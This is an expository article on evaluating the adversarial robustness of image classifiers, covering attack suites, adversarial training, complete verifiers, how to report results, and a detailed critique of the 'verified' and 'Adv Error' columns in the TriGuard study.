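- Square Attack, which alters square patches at random and keeps the alterations that help. It uses the network's scores but no gradients.

An image counts as correct only if it survives all four.

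The second loss, the difference of logits ratio, addresses a weakness of cross-entropy. Multiplying all ten scores of the cat photograph by 1,000 leaves the highest score highest, so no label in the ball changes and the network is exactly as robust as before. But the cross-entropy loss becomes log(1 + e^(−800)), which a computer rounds to zero, and the gradient is zero too. PGD then has no direction to move in and finds no adversarial example. The difference of logits ratio divides the correct class's lead over the target class by a gap between other scores, so the factor of 1,000 cancels.

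AutoAttack is slow on large networks. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) reports running times of about 115 and 177 hours on a single GPU for two of the strongest CIFAR-10 networks. Some researchers therefore run a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and attacks a fixed quarter of the test images, and its scores are about 0.5% higher than the published ones. Leaving out an attack can raise a score but cannot lower it.

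### A defence that a stronger attack broke

Even a well-designed fixed set of attacks can fail badly. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed the defence "Ensemble everything everywhere". It makes several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions, reads class scores from several layers of the network, and combines those scores with an operation called CrossMax, which is meant to stop any one layer from deciding the answer. CrossMax subtracts the top score within each layer, then subtracts the top score for each class across the layers, and takes the third-highest remaining value for each class.

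In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the defence with its official code and attacked it at 8/255 on 100 CIFAR-10 test images. Each row of the table adds to the attack in the row above, except the third, which replaces AutoAttack with PGD.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
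| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| …aimed at a copy that averages the layers in place of CrossMax | 32.6% |
| …with gradients averaged over many random draws | 27.5% |
| …with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% |

Combining this attack with a second one, based on Auto-PGD, lowered the upper bound on robust accuracy to 10.9%. The defence and its actual robust accuracy were the same in every row.

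The cause was gradient masking, which means that the gradients at an image do not point towards the nearest adversarial examples. The defence adds fresh noise every time it runs, so its loss surface is full of spikes, and CrossMax hides the useful directions that remain. An attacker can smooth out the spikes by averaging over many runs. To get round CrossMax, the attacker can build adversarial examples against a copy of the model without it, and these often work on the original too.

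Two existing tests would have given a warning. One plots the loss around an image. The other checks the attack by retraining the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then running the attack to see whether it finds one. The attack code from the original evaluation succeeded only 60% of the time on this second test, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence that the defence was robust. Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard tools such as AutoAttack are not sufficient, and that defenders need adaptive attacks, designed for the particular defence. They write that earlier defences without proofs, apart from those based on adversarial training, "all end up broken without exception".

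### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues established in its modern form, makes the attack part of the training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the average of the highest loss in each image's ball:

minimise over θ the average of max L(x′), with x′ in B_ε(x).

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it with PGD. For each batch of images, the program attacks the current network, computes the loss on the altered images, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. With ten PGD steps, each weight update requires eleven gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

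PGD can miss the worst image in the ball, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. Training that reduces this loss may not reduce the maximum, because the network could learn to mask its gradients from the attack used in training. Attacks with many steps and other losses have revealed such masking less often with adversarial training than with other defences, which is evidence of real robustness but not proof.

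### Attack accuracies in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the accuracy under attack of more than 120 networks. Its organisers run AutoAttack on every entry and also accept results from adaptive attacks. An entry's "best known" figure is the lowest accuracy that any valid attack has produced. The organisers concede that adaptive attacks are useful, but argue that they are mostly unnecessary if the leaderboard restricts the kinds of network it admits. The table gives seven of RobustBench's entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

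| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and others, 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse added (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| A neural ODE, a network defined by a differential equation (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| A five-layer network trained for verification (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.64% |
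| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| An undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first entry leads in 2026, at 73.71%. Its developers trained it adversarially on the 50,000 real images and 300 million synthetic ones. MeanSparse, an operator that removes small variations inside the network, seemed to raise robust accuracy by a point and a half, but an attack adapted to it lowered the figure by more than two points, leaving no detectable improvement. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks networks by AutoAttack alone and so lists MeanSparse as the most robust.

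Making a classifier robust to attack lowers its accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks on the ℓ∞ leaderboard with undefended ones. The defended networks average 87.49% clean accuracy, 12 points below the best undefended classifier, at 99.5%. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, since the average loss is 7.6 points against undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The ten most robust networks average 93.65%, still nearly six points below the best undefended classifier.

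### Closing in from both sides

The leader's 73.71% means that attackers have found counterexamples or ordinary errors for 26.29% of the test images. Nothing on the leaderboard proves that the network is robust on any of the remaining images, so its robust accuracy is only proven to lie between 0 and 73.71%, although years of attacks on similar networks make a figure near the top far more likely. The five-layer network in the same table is much weaker, but its robust accuracy is known more precisely. Its certified accuracy on RobustBench is 32.24% and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so its robust accuracy lies within a range of 40 images in 10,000.

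Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, showed early on how a complete verifier can narrow such a range from both ends. They ran their verifier for up to 1,200 seconds on each test image. Each proof raised the lower end, and each counterexample reduced the upper end. The table shows their reported errors converted to accuracies.

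| Network | Clean accuracy | Range from PGD and earlier proofs | Range from the complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, 2/255 | 60.86% | 46.41% to 51.77% | 49.80% to 50.16% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, 8/255 | 27.07% | 21.48% to 23.48% | 22.40% to 22.71% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.4 | 73.87% | 37.51% to 60.78% | 51.02% exactly |

On the first network, the verifier found counterexamples for 161 images that had survived PGD. PGD did much worse on the MNIST network with its very large radius. That network classified 22.85% of the test images correctly at first even though they had counterexamples. PGD found counterexamples for only 13.09% of the test images, so it missed more than two in five of the vulnerable ones. Tjeng and colleagues note that PGD is most likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example lies almost at the edge of the ball. In that case,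 only a small part of the ball is misclassified, as in the one-input example.

These networks were easier to verify because their developers had trained them with a verifier's bounds in mind. An adversarially trained MNIST network of the same design as the one in the last row took nearly forty times as long to verify per image at a radius of 0.1, and the verifier could only narrow its robust accuracy to between 92.79% and 95.79%.

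### Four networks from 2026

The report on the 2026 verification competition applies the same method to stronger classifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 designs, a seven-layer convolutional network (CNN-7) and a wider version, each trained with a form of certified training once for 2/255 and once for 8/255. They ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and report the clean accuracy, certified accuracy and share of timeouts for each trained network.

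Those three figures are enough to sort every image into one of four groups. For CNN-7 at 2/255, clean accuracy is 83.54%, so the network misclassifies 1,646 images before any change. The verifier proved 6,604 images robust and ran out of time on 658. That leaves 1,092 images which the network classifies correctly but for which the verifier found a counterexample. Robust accuracy would be highest if every unknown image turned out to be robust:

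certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ certified accuracy + unknown share.

For this network the upper end is 66.04% + 6.58% = 72.62%.

| | CNN-7, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7, 2/255 | CNN-7, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 1,646 | 1,463 | 4,281 | 4,226 |
| Falsified | 1,092 | 1,076 | 2,036 | 2,182 |
| Verified | 6,604 | 6,028 | 3,549 | 3,460 |
| Unknown | 658 | 1,433 | 134 | 132 |
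| Robust accuracy | 66.04% to 72.62% | 60.28% to 74.61% | 35.49% to 36.83% | 34.60% to 35.92% |

Although CNN-7's certified accuracy at 2/255 is nearly six points higher, either network could be the more robust, because the wide network's range of possible robust accuracies contains the whole of CNN-7's. If the same fraction of unknown images is robust in both, the wide network is more robust once that fraction exceeds about 74%. The wide network also makes fewer errors on unaltered images, and the verifier falsified slightly fewer of its answers, but it clearly has more images that are hard to decide.

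At 8/255 the ranges are narrow but still overlap between 35.49% and 35.92%. The verifier proved 89 more images robust for CNN-7 than for the wide network. The wide network could therefore be more robust only if at least 90 of its 132 unknown images were robust, plus one more for each of CNN-7's unknown images that is robust. The certified figures probably rank the two networks correctly, though this isn't proven.

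More computing time can narrow a range but never widen it, because a sound verifier's verdicts are final. The 1,433 timeouts on the wide network alone took 398 hours of computation. A stronger attack can also narrow the range, because each counterexample it finds among the unknown images lowers the upper end by 0.01 percentage points.

### What a report has to state

A certified accuracy means little without the test conditions, because each of them can change the result. For CNN-7 at 2/255, an adequate statement would be: "ℓ∞ ball, ε = 2/255 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1; all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images; α,β-CROWN, 1,000 seconds per image; 1,646 misclassified, 1,092 falsified, 6,604 verified, 658 unknown."

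The norm is the rule for measuring how much an image has changed. RobustBench keeps a separate leaderboard for the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with a radius of 0.5. Defended networks there average 76.36% accuracy under attack, compared with 53.44% on the ℓ∞ leaderboard. The two averages cover different sets of altered images, so they don't show which networks are better.

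The meaning of a radius depends on the pixel scale. After scaling pixels to between 0 and 1, many training programs also subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. A radius of 8/255 on the resulting scale is about 2/255 on the 0 to 1 scale. The table of the four networks shows how much easier the smaller radius is. RobustBench flags even entries whose developers used 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

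The choice of images can matter even more. The competition's benchmark based on these networks has ten images per network, and the organisers deliberately chose three of the ten to be timeouts. For another benchmark, with vision transformers on CIFAR-10, the designers removed every image for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 restarts and every image that a simple CROWN-like method could prove. This is a sensible way to compare verifiers on hard problems, but the share of these problems that a tool solves is not an estimate of a network's robust accuracy.

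Some studies leave out images that the network misclassifies even without perturbation. This raises CNN-7's verified accuracy from 66.04% to 79.1%, because the verifier proved robustness for 6,604 of the 8,354 correctly classified images. Both percentages are legitimate, but readers need to know which one is in the table.

The statement should name the verifier and the time limit because they determine how many robust images remain unproved. It should also name the machine, since a GPU and a laptop can do different amounts of computation in 1,000 seconds. Falsified and unknown images should be counted separately because readers often assume that every image without a proof has been falsified. The wide network's certified accuracy of 60.28% at 2/255 leaves 39.72% of the images without a proof, but more than a third of those have not been falsified either.

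Counterexamples need checking as well. The first version of the attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" had a bug. It ran several stages and measured each stage's changes from the end of the previous one, so the final images could lie far outside the permitted ball. Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the error. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original images and the unmodified defence. Since 2026, the organisers of the verification competition have also required counterexamples to lie inside the permitted set with no numerical tolerance.

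*TriGuard*, by Mahato and colleagues, gives each model a single pass or fail. That cannot replace these counts, because robustness at a given radius is a property of a network at one image. If a pass requires a proof for every test image, any CIFAR-10 classifier that misclassifies a test image fails, including all four networks in the table. If it requires a proof for only one image, the result depends on which image is chosen. With a random image, CNN-7 at 2/255 would pass about two times in three, and the much less robust 8/255 version about one time in three. If ten random images must all pass, CNN-7 at 2/255 would pass less than 2% of the time. A fail could also mean either a counterexample or a timeout.

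*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* notes that a single counterexample refutes a certificate for a particular image but does not refute an attack accuracy of 73%, because that figure already allows for failures on 27% of the images.

### Sampling error

All these figures describe 10,000 particular photographs. Someone who wants to know how the classifier would do on new photographs from the same source has to allow for chance in the selection. If a share p of n randomly chosen images is verified, then at 95% confidence the error is about

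± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

With p = 0.6604 and n = 10,000 this gives ±0.93 of a percentage point. For smaller samples with the same certified accuracy, it grows quickly:

| Images tested | Error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points |
| 2,500 | ±1.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.9 points |
| 100 | ±9.3 points |

Using a quarter of the test set raised the scores in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* by 0.5%, which is well within the range expected from chance alone. Zhang and colleagues' attack on 100 images has an error of about six points, which is small compared with the fifty-point fall they measured.

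More computing time does not reduce sampling error, which adds to the uncertainty from unknown images. For CNN-7 at 2/255, the range for new photographs is about 65.1% to 73.5%. At 8/255, the two networks' certified accuracies differ by 0.89 percentage points, less than the sampling error on either. Because both networks were tested on the same images, an analyst could compare them more precisely by counting the images on which the verifier proved only one network robust. This requires the verdict for each image, which is a good reason to publish those verdicts.

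### The largest safe radius for each image

Even a complete set of counts describes robustness at only one radius. Two networks may both be robust on 60% of the images at 2/255, but one may fail on most of those images at 3/255 while the other remains robust on most of them up to 8/255. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues propose reporting each image's critical ε, the largest radius at which a verifier can prove that the network still classifies the image correctly. The distribution of these values over many images, called a robustness distribution, gives the certified accuracy at every radius, which is the share of images whose critical ε is at least that large.

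A verifier checks robustness at one given radius, so finding the critical ε takes a search. A proof at one radius also holds at every smaller one, and a counterexample also holds at every larger one. Suppose the candidates are 1/255 to 15/255. Ordinary binary search would try 8/255 first and need four runs, one after another. Bosman and colleagues run several at once. With three in parallel, they could try 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255. If the run at 8/255 finds a counterexample first, they can stop the run at 12/255. If the run at 4/255 then yields a proof, only 5/255, 6/255 and 7/255 remain, and one more round finds the critical value. When a run times out, the search can still return a proved radius, but the true critical value may be larger.

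For 11 of 12 simple, widely used MNIST classifiers, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. Many images therefore have small safe radii and a few have very large ones. The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly. Images that were robust in one network also tended to be robust in others, though less so for test images. Some images that were easy to attack in one network were hard to attack in another. Adversarial training usually shifted the whole distribution towards larger radii, and most of the resulting distributions were no longer log-normal.

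The choice of verifier also affects the robustness distribution. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example for small MNIST networks and compared it with the best lower bounds from incomplete verifiers of the time. Those bounds averaged less than half the true distance, so a distribution built from them would make these networks look much less robust than they are.

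An average does not show how fragile the weakest cases are. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* tries to examine those cases by deliberately mislabelling 1% of the training images, chosen because a reference network found them easy to confuse, and adversarially training a CIFAR-10 network on the result. It then searches for small changes to the mislabelled images that make the network return their original labels. At 8/255, the search succeeded for 91.10% of the mislabelled images that the network had learned, while an ordinary attack overturned only 36.82% of correct answers on normal images. The gap is partly due to choosing mislabelled images that lie near a border between classes, but it does show that a network can have a respectable average and still have a group of images on which its answer is very easy to change.

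Bosman and colleagues found that, even with α,β-CROWN, complete verification required too much computation to give reliable distributions for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The search needs several verifier runs per image, whereas certified accuracy needs only one. The search also converges on the radius at which the lowest margin in the ball is close to zero, where the verifier has to compute its tightest bounds.

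## What does the "verified" column in the TriGuard study measure?

In June 2025, Mahato and colleagues published TriGuard, a framework for judging the safety of image classifiers. Their main results table has one row per model and two columns of ticks and crosses. The "FormalVerif" column is the "verified" label, and the "CROWN-IBP" column gives the result of a separate test with an established bounding method.

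TriGuard argues that high accuracy does not make a classifier reliable, and that developers, auditors and regulators should also consider its robustness and its attributions, which score each pixel by how much it seems to have influenced the answer. The study's central finding is that a model can pass verification and still have unstable attributions. The meaning of this finding depends on what a model has to do to pass.

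The study trained each of five architectures on MNIST, on FashionMNIST (grey-scale pictures of clothing) and on CIFAR-10, for five epochs (passes through the training images). SimpleCNN is a small convolutional network, and MobileNetV3 Large is a compact design for phones. ResNet50 and ResNet101 are deep networks with residual connections. In DenseNet121, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. The paper describes no adversarial or certified training, so these are undefended networks. Training did include "entropy regularisation", an extra loss term that depends on how widely the loss gradient spreads over the pixels.

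These are the CIFAR-10 results for accuracy and the two verdicts:

| Model | Accuracy | "Adv Error" | FormalVerif | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN | 71.94% | 0.40% | ✗ | ✗ |
| MobileNetV3 Large | 56.27% | 0.10% | ✗ | ✗ |
| ResNet50 | 57.40% | 0.00% | ✓ | ✗ |
| ResNet101 | 58.66% | 0.40% | ✓ | ✗ |
| DenseNet121 | 76.21% | 0.00% | ✗ | ✗ |

TriGuard treats ResNet50's 0.00% error rate as a good result and its unstable attributions as a weakness that the error rate does not show. Across all three datasets, 11 of the 15 models have a FormalVerif tick and only one has a CROWN-IBP tick. The paper does not state how many images a model must pass to earn either tick, or the radius used for either column.

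### Two checks behind one tick

Mahato and colleagues define a network as robust at an image if it gives the same answer throughout the perturbation ball around that image. Yang and colleagues use "robust" in the same sense, so a network can be "formally robust" on a photograph that it misclassifies. ResNet50 misclassifies 42.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and under this definition those images can still count toward its tick in the "verified" column.

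The first check is a PGD search. If it finds no counterexample after T steps of size α, TriGuard calls the model "locally robust". A failed attack does not prove that no counterexample exists, and TriGuard gives no values for T or α, so a reader cannot tell how thorough the search was.

Those settings matter greatly. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, note that evaluators have long recommended at least 1,000 steps. Most successful attacks need far fewer, but the network misclassifies some images only after thousands. Other kinds of attack depend on their settings too. The paper that introduced AutoAttack, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), tests Square Attack on a defence that gives misleading gradients. The defence's accuracy was 20.44%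 with 5,000 queries and one start, but 8.0%, measured on 500 images, with 10,000 queries and ten random restarts.

The second check is a "simplified" interval bound propagation check. TriGuard defines two images, x − ε and x + ε, and the model passes "if the predicted class dominates across all bounds". This description fits two very different computations.

The program may run real IBP, with x − ε and x + ε as the ends of the starting intervals, in which case a positive result would be a proof. Or it may run the network on the two images x − ε and x + ε and compare the labels, which tests two corners of the ball and proves nothing about the rest.

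The ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners. This check tests two of them, the photograph made uniformly darker and the photograph made uniformly brighter, but an attacker could make far worse changes. For example, if the margin is p − q + 0.5, where p and q are pixel values between −1 and 1, then it is 0.5 when both pixels are at −1 or both are at 1. When p is −1 and q is 1, the margin is −1.5, so the network fails at a corner that the check does not test.

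The gap is much larger with thousands of pixels. If a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, with positive and negative weights mixed at random, uniform brightening changes the score about as little as random noise does. Either change is roughly a fiftieth of what an attacker can achieve. The weights of a trained network are not random, so this figure is only a guide.

### A network that passes both checks

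A network with a single input shows that the two checks can both succeed on a case that is not robust. Take the margin from the earlier falsified case,

m = 2·ReLU(x) − x − 0.1 = |x| − 0.1,

and let x range over [−1, 0.5], the ball of radius 0.75 around −0.25. The network is wrong whenever x lies strictly between −0.1 and 0.1.

| Method | What it computes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The two corners | margins of 0.9 at x = −1 and 0.4 at x = 0.5 | passes |
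| PGD from −0.25 with step 0.75 | margins of 0.15 at −0.25 and 0.4 at 0.5, alternating for ever | passes |
| Real IBP | a lower bound of −0.6 on the margin | unknown |
| One run of the network at x = 0 | a margin of −0.1 | falsified |

As in the earlier example of PGD with too large a step, every move jumps over the inputs that the network misclassifies, so the search could run for a million steps without finding a counterexample.

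Real IBP avoids this mistake. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 0.5, so the lowest combination IBP allows is 2 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.6. Because this bound is negative, the program reports no proof.

The attack can succeed from a different starting point. Tjeng and colleagues write that PGD succeeds only if it starts in the "basin of attraction" of an adversarial example. With a step of 0.75, the basin consists of the inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, where the network is already wrong, and those between −0.85 and −0.65, from which one step lands in that region. These two ranges have a total length of 0.4 in an interval of length 1.5, so a single random start succeeds about 27% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds more than 95% of the time. Reducing the step to 0.1 also makes the attack succeed.

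Such cycles also occur in real image classifiers. Doldo and colleagues found that fixed-step PGD often falls into them, sometimes alternating between just two images. They save computing time by stopping the attack once it returns to an earlier image, since it can only repeat itself from then on. They saw these cycles on the surface of the ball and none in its interior, and the cycles often occurred on images that seemed to be robust. A cycle that jumps over a counterexample, as in this one-input network, may therefore be rare in practice. But if a program's only output is "no counterexample found", users can't tell whether the image is robust or the attack jumped over a counterexample.

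### Which check did the authors run?

The results suggest that FormalVerif was not real IBP. *Examples*, from the documentation of the widely used verification library auto_LiRPA, describes IBP's bounds as usually "very loose" even on a small adversarially trained network. Yet a 50-layer and a 101-layer network with ordinary training both have a FormalVerif tick on CIFAR-10. CROWN-IBP, which usually gives tighter bounds than IBP, proved neither of them robust. If both columns used the same radius, ten models passed the weaker method but not the stronger one.

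TriGuard also says, in its discussion of DenseNet121 on MNIST, that the model passed "our empirical verification check". "Empirical" accurately describes a PGD search or a test of two corner images, and a column heading such as "No counterexample found" would have meant the same thing. The word fits badly with the abstract, which lists "formal robustness verification" as the first part of the framework.

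On this reading, ResNet50's tick means that neither the search nor the interval-style check changed the network's answer, on an unknown number of images and at an unknown radius. This is a useful screening test, because a model that fails a PGD search is not robust at that image, but passing it gives no lower bound on robust accuracy.

### An error rate below the clean error

The "Adv Error" column has a separate problem. The table lists 0.00% for ResNet50, but the model classifies 57.40% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so its clean error is 42.60%, and its adversarial error on the same images cannot be lower than that.

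The listed adversarial error is below the clean error in 13 of the 15 rows, not only for ResNet50. For SimpleCNN on MNIST, the difference is small enough (1.40% against 1.49%) that a different sample of images could explain it. Random sampling cannot explain the CIFAR-10 rows. All 27 values in the paper's two tables of results are multiples of 0.1%, which suggests that the attack was run on about 1,000 images per model. A network with a clean error of 42.60% has practically no chance of classifying 1,000 randomly chosen images without a mistake.

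The values would be implausibly low if the column instead contained the share of initially correct answers that the attack overturned. Nine undefended CIFAR-10 networks would each have kept at least 99.5% of their correct answers at a radius of 0.3. The leading defended network on RobustBench keeps about 79% of its correct answers at 8/255, a radius nearly ten times smaller.

The most likely explanation is that the column contains attack accuracy under the wrong heading. In the description of the protocol, Mahato and colleagues list "Accuracy under PGD attack" among the recorded quantities, with ε = 0.1 for MNIST and FashionMNIST and ε = 0.3 for CIFAR-10. Three observations support this explanation:

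- Attack accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, and none of the 27 values does.
- An undefended network should score close to zero at these radii. RobustBench's undefended WideResNet has an attack accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of only three PGD steps to fool an undefended ResNet50 on larger photographs, at a radius of 4/255.
- The five models average 7.0% on MNIST, 2.5% on FashionMNIST and 0.2% on CIFAR-10. If these were error rates, CIFAR-10 would be the easiest of the three datasets to defend, even though its images are the hardest to classify and the attack radius is three times as large. As accuracies, the numbers fall in the order one would expect.

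If this is right, the results that look best are the worst. TriGuard reports that ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 "maintains 0.00% adversarial error", but an attack accuracy of 0.00% means that the model got every image wrong under attack. The same applies to DenseNet121 on all three datasets.

It also makes ResNet50's tick harder to understand. If FormalVerif had used the same images, radius and PGD settings, the search would have found a counterexample for every correctly classified image. The tick may come from a smaller radius, a weaker search, or an image that the network misclassified before any perturbation. All three are consistent with the paper's description, and each would give the tick a different meaning.

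### Verdicts that changed after retraining

Mahato and colleagues also trained four of the five architectures without entropy regularisation. On CIFAR-10, all four have the opposite FormalVerif verdict in the two tables:

| Model | Accuracy without | Verdict without | Accuracy with | Verdict with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN | 71.95% | ✓ | 71.94% | ✗ |
| MobileNetV3 Large | 50.18% | ✓ | 56.27% | ✗ |
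| ResNet50 | 43.87% | ✗ | 57.40% | ✓ |
| ResNet101 | 51.15% | ✗ | 58.66% | ✓ |

The two versions of SimpleCNN differ in accuracy by one test image in 10,000, yet one is "verified" and the other is not. Regularisation might have changed the network's robustness without affecting its accuracy, but only if it also made the two smaller networks less robust and the two ResNets more robust. The TriGuard paper gives no reason why it would.

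A verdict based on one image or a handful could easily change like this whenever someone retrains the network. Four changes out of four do not prove that chance is the cause. If each verdict were a coin toss, all four would change one time in sixteen, and systematic effects could produce the same pattern. Training each network several times from different random starting weights would help separate chance from systematic effects by showing how often the verdict changes when the method stays the same.

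The tables also don't show that regularisation improves verification. TriGuard says that the sparser attributions it encourages go with "higher verification success". Of the 12 combinations of architecture and dataset that appear in both tables, 10 have a FormalVerif tick without regularisation and 9 have one with it, a difference too small to mean anything.

The paper also has smaller discrepancies. Its protocol mentions 18 combinations of model and dataset, but five architectures and three datasets make 15. For SimpleCNN on MNIST without regularisation, one table lists an accuracy of 98.99% and another lists 98.51%. The two accuracies may come from different training runs, which would be another reason to report how much results vary between runs.

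### One CROWN-IBP pass in fifteen

The CROWN-IBP column is better evidence because the method is sound. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced it for certified training, and TriGuard applies its bounds to networks that are already trained. The method computes intervals for the hidden units with IBP, which takes little compute, and then works backwards from the margin using CROWN's linear bounds. If the implementation is correct, a tick is a proof for whichever images the study tested. Only SimpleCNN on MNIST has this tick.

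A cross means only that the method produced no proof. Mahato and colleagues report the crosses even though these make the FormalVerif ticks beside them less convincing. They attribute the failures on deeper networks to dropout layers and complex connections, which "disrupt symbolic bound propagation".

Dropout sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero during training, so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. This randomness would be awkward for a verifier, but dropout is normally switched off once training ends. The *Dropout* page in the documentation for PyTorch, the most common programming library for neural networks, states that the layer then computes the identity function, meaning it passes its input on unchanged. The layer therefore adds nothing for a verifier to bound.

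The standard versions of these architectures may not have used dropout even in training. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.densenet*, the dropout rate in DenseNet121's dense layers is zero unless the user changes it. The basic residual block in PyTorch's ResNet code has convolutions, batch normalisation, ReLUs and an addition, but no dropout. The study may have used modified versions. It may also have run the verifier with the network still in training mode. Dropout could then have interfered, but the verifier would have been examining a different function from the one that classifies images.

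Complex connections were once an obstacle because early bound-propagation programs handled only simple chains of layers. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and Zhang, 2020) removed much of this difficulty by extending CROWN and related methods to general computational graphs, which describe a network as a set of operations and the connections between them. The paper applies this to certified training of a DenseNet and other designs that earlier work had not supported. The resulting library, auto_LiRPA, derives the bounds automatically from a network written in PyTorch and includes CROWN-IBP among its methods. Its sample models for CIFAR-10 include a DenseNet and a ResNet18. An older or home-made implementation could still have failed on DenseNet121, so the TriGuard study's explanation may be accurate for the program it used, but it does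 not describe a general limit of verifiers in 2025.

SimpleCNN fits this explanation least well, because it passes CROWN-IBP on MNIST but fails on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. If a layer or connection in its design had stopped the computation, it should have failed on MNIST too, assuming the design was the same throughout. The difference more likely comes from the trained weights, the images or the radius. Ordinary training does nothing to keep a verifier's bounds tight, and harder images leave smaller margins to prove.

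Some models may have failed verification because they were not robust. The TriGuard study cites DenseNet121's "Adv Error" of 0.00% on MNIST as evidence that the network withstands attack and that current verifiers are too limited to certify it. If that figure is actually the network's accuracy under attack at ε = 0.1, PGD defeated it on every image tested. No sound method could then have certified a correct answer on any of those images at that radius, and the cross in the "verified" column would be correct.

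Mahato and colleagues suggest DeepPoly and α-CROWN as next steps. Both would improve on CROWN-IBP for networks with ordinary training, but the table would still need counts instead of ticks. auto_LiRPA's CIFAR-10 example takes a trained network and a stated ε and computes a verified error, the percentage of test images for which it finds no proof of a correct answer. The 2019 CROWN-IBP paper reports its results the same way and names the method behind each figure. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with Gowal and colleagues' method, it lists a verified error of 73.52% with IBP and 72.91% with linear and mixed-integer programming.

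## Why do deep networks on CIFAR-10 often fail verification?

A verifier can fail to prove a correct answer for five reasons:

- The network misclassifies the unaltered image.
- The perturbation ball contains a counterexample.
- The network is robust on the image, but the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove it.
- The verifier could decide the image eventually, but runs out of time.
- The verifier does not support one of the network's operations.

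Misclassified images and counterexamples are faults of the network, so a better verifier would not remove them. Loose bounds, timeouts and unsupported operations are limits of the verifier. In a complete verifier, loose bounds lead to timeouts because the program keeps splitting the problem into cases until it reaches the time limit.

The mix of reasons varies widely, even among the four CIFAR-10 networks that Ladner and colleagues describe. The table breaks down the images for which α,β-CROWN found no proof.

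| Network | Images without a proof | Misclassified | Falsified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, 2/255 | 3,396 | 48% | 32% | 19% |
| Wide CNN-7, 2/255 | 3,972 | 37% | 27% | 36% |
| CNN-7, 8/255 | 6,451 | 66% | 32% | 2% |
| Wide CNN-7, 8/255 | 6,540 | 65% | 33% | 2% |

At 8/255, nearly every missing proof is due to the network rather than the verifier. But all four networks had certified training, which makes a network easier to verify. Networks without it fail for a different mix of reasons.

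### Counterexamples in ordinary networks

Ordinary training can produce a network with no robust predictions to verify at a perturbation size of 8/255. RobustBench's undefended WideResNet classifies 94.78% of test images correctly, but attacks find a counterexample for every one of those images, so even a perfect verifier could not prove the network robust on any of them.

The evidence at 2/255 is more limited. In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) ran a verifier on a small CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. It proved none of 512 test images robust at ε = 0.008, just over 2/255. They report only the verified share for this network, so the result does not show how many of those images have real counterexamples and how many are robust but could not be proved so.

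Adversarial training removes many counterexamples but doesn't make the remaining images easy to verify. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, trained CNN-7 against ten-step PGD at 8/255. Over five runs, the network averaged 77.07% clean accuracy and 40.14% accuracy under AutoAttack. Out of 10,000 test images, about 2,290 were misclassified, 3,690 had a counterexample and 4,010 survived the attack. IBP proved none of the 4,010 robust. Many of them probably are, so loose bounds are the likely main cause of these failures.

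### How intervals grow from layer to layer

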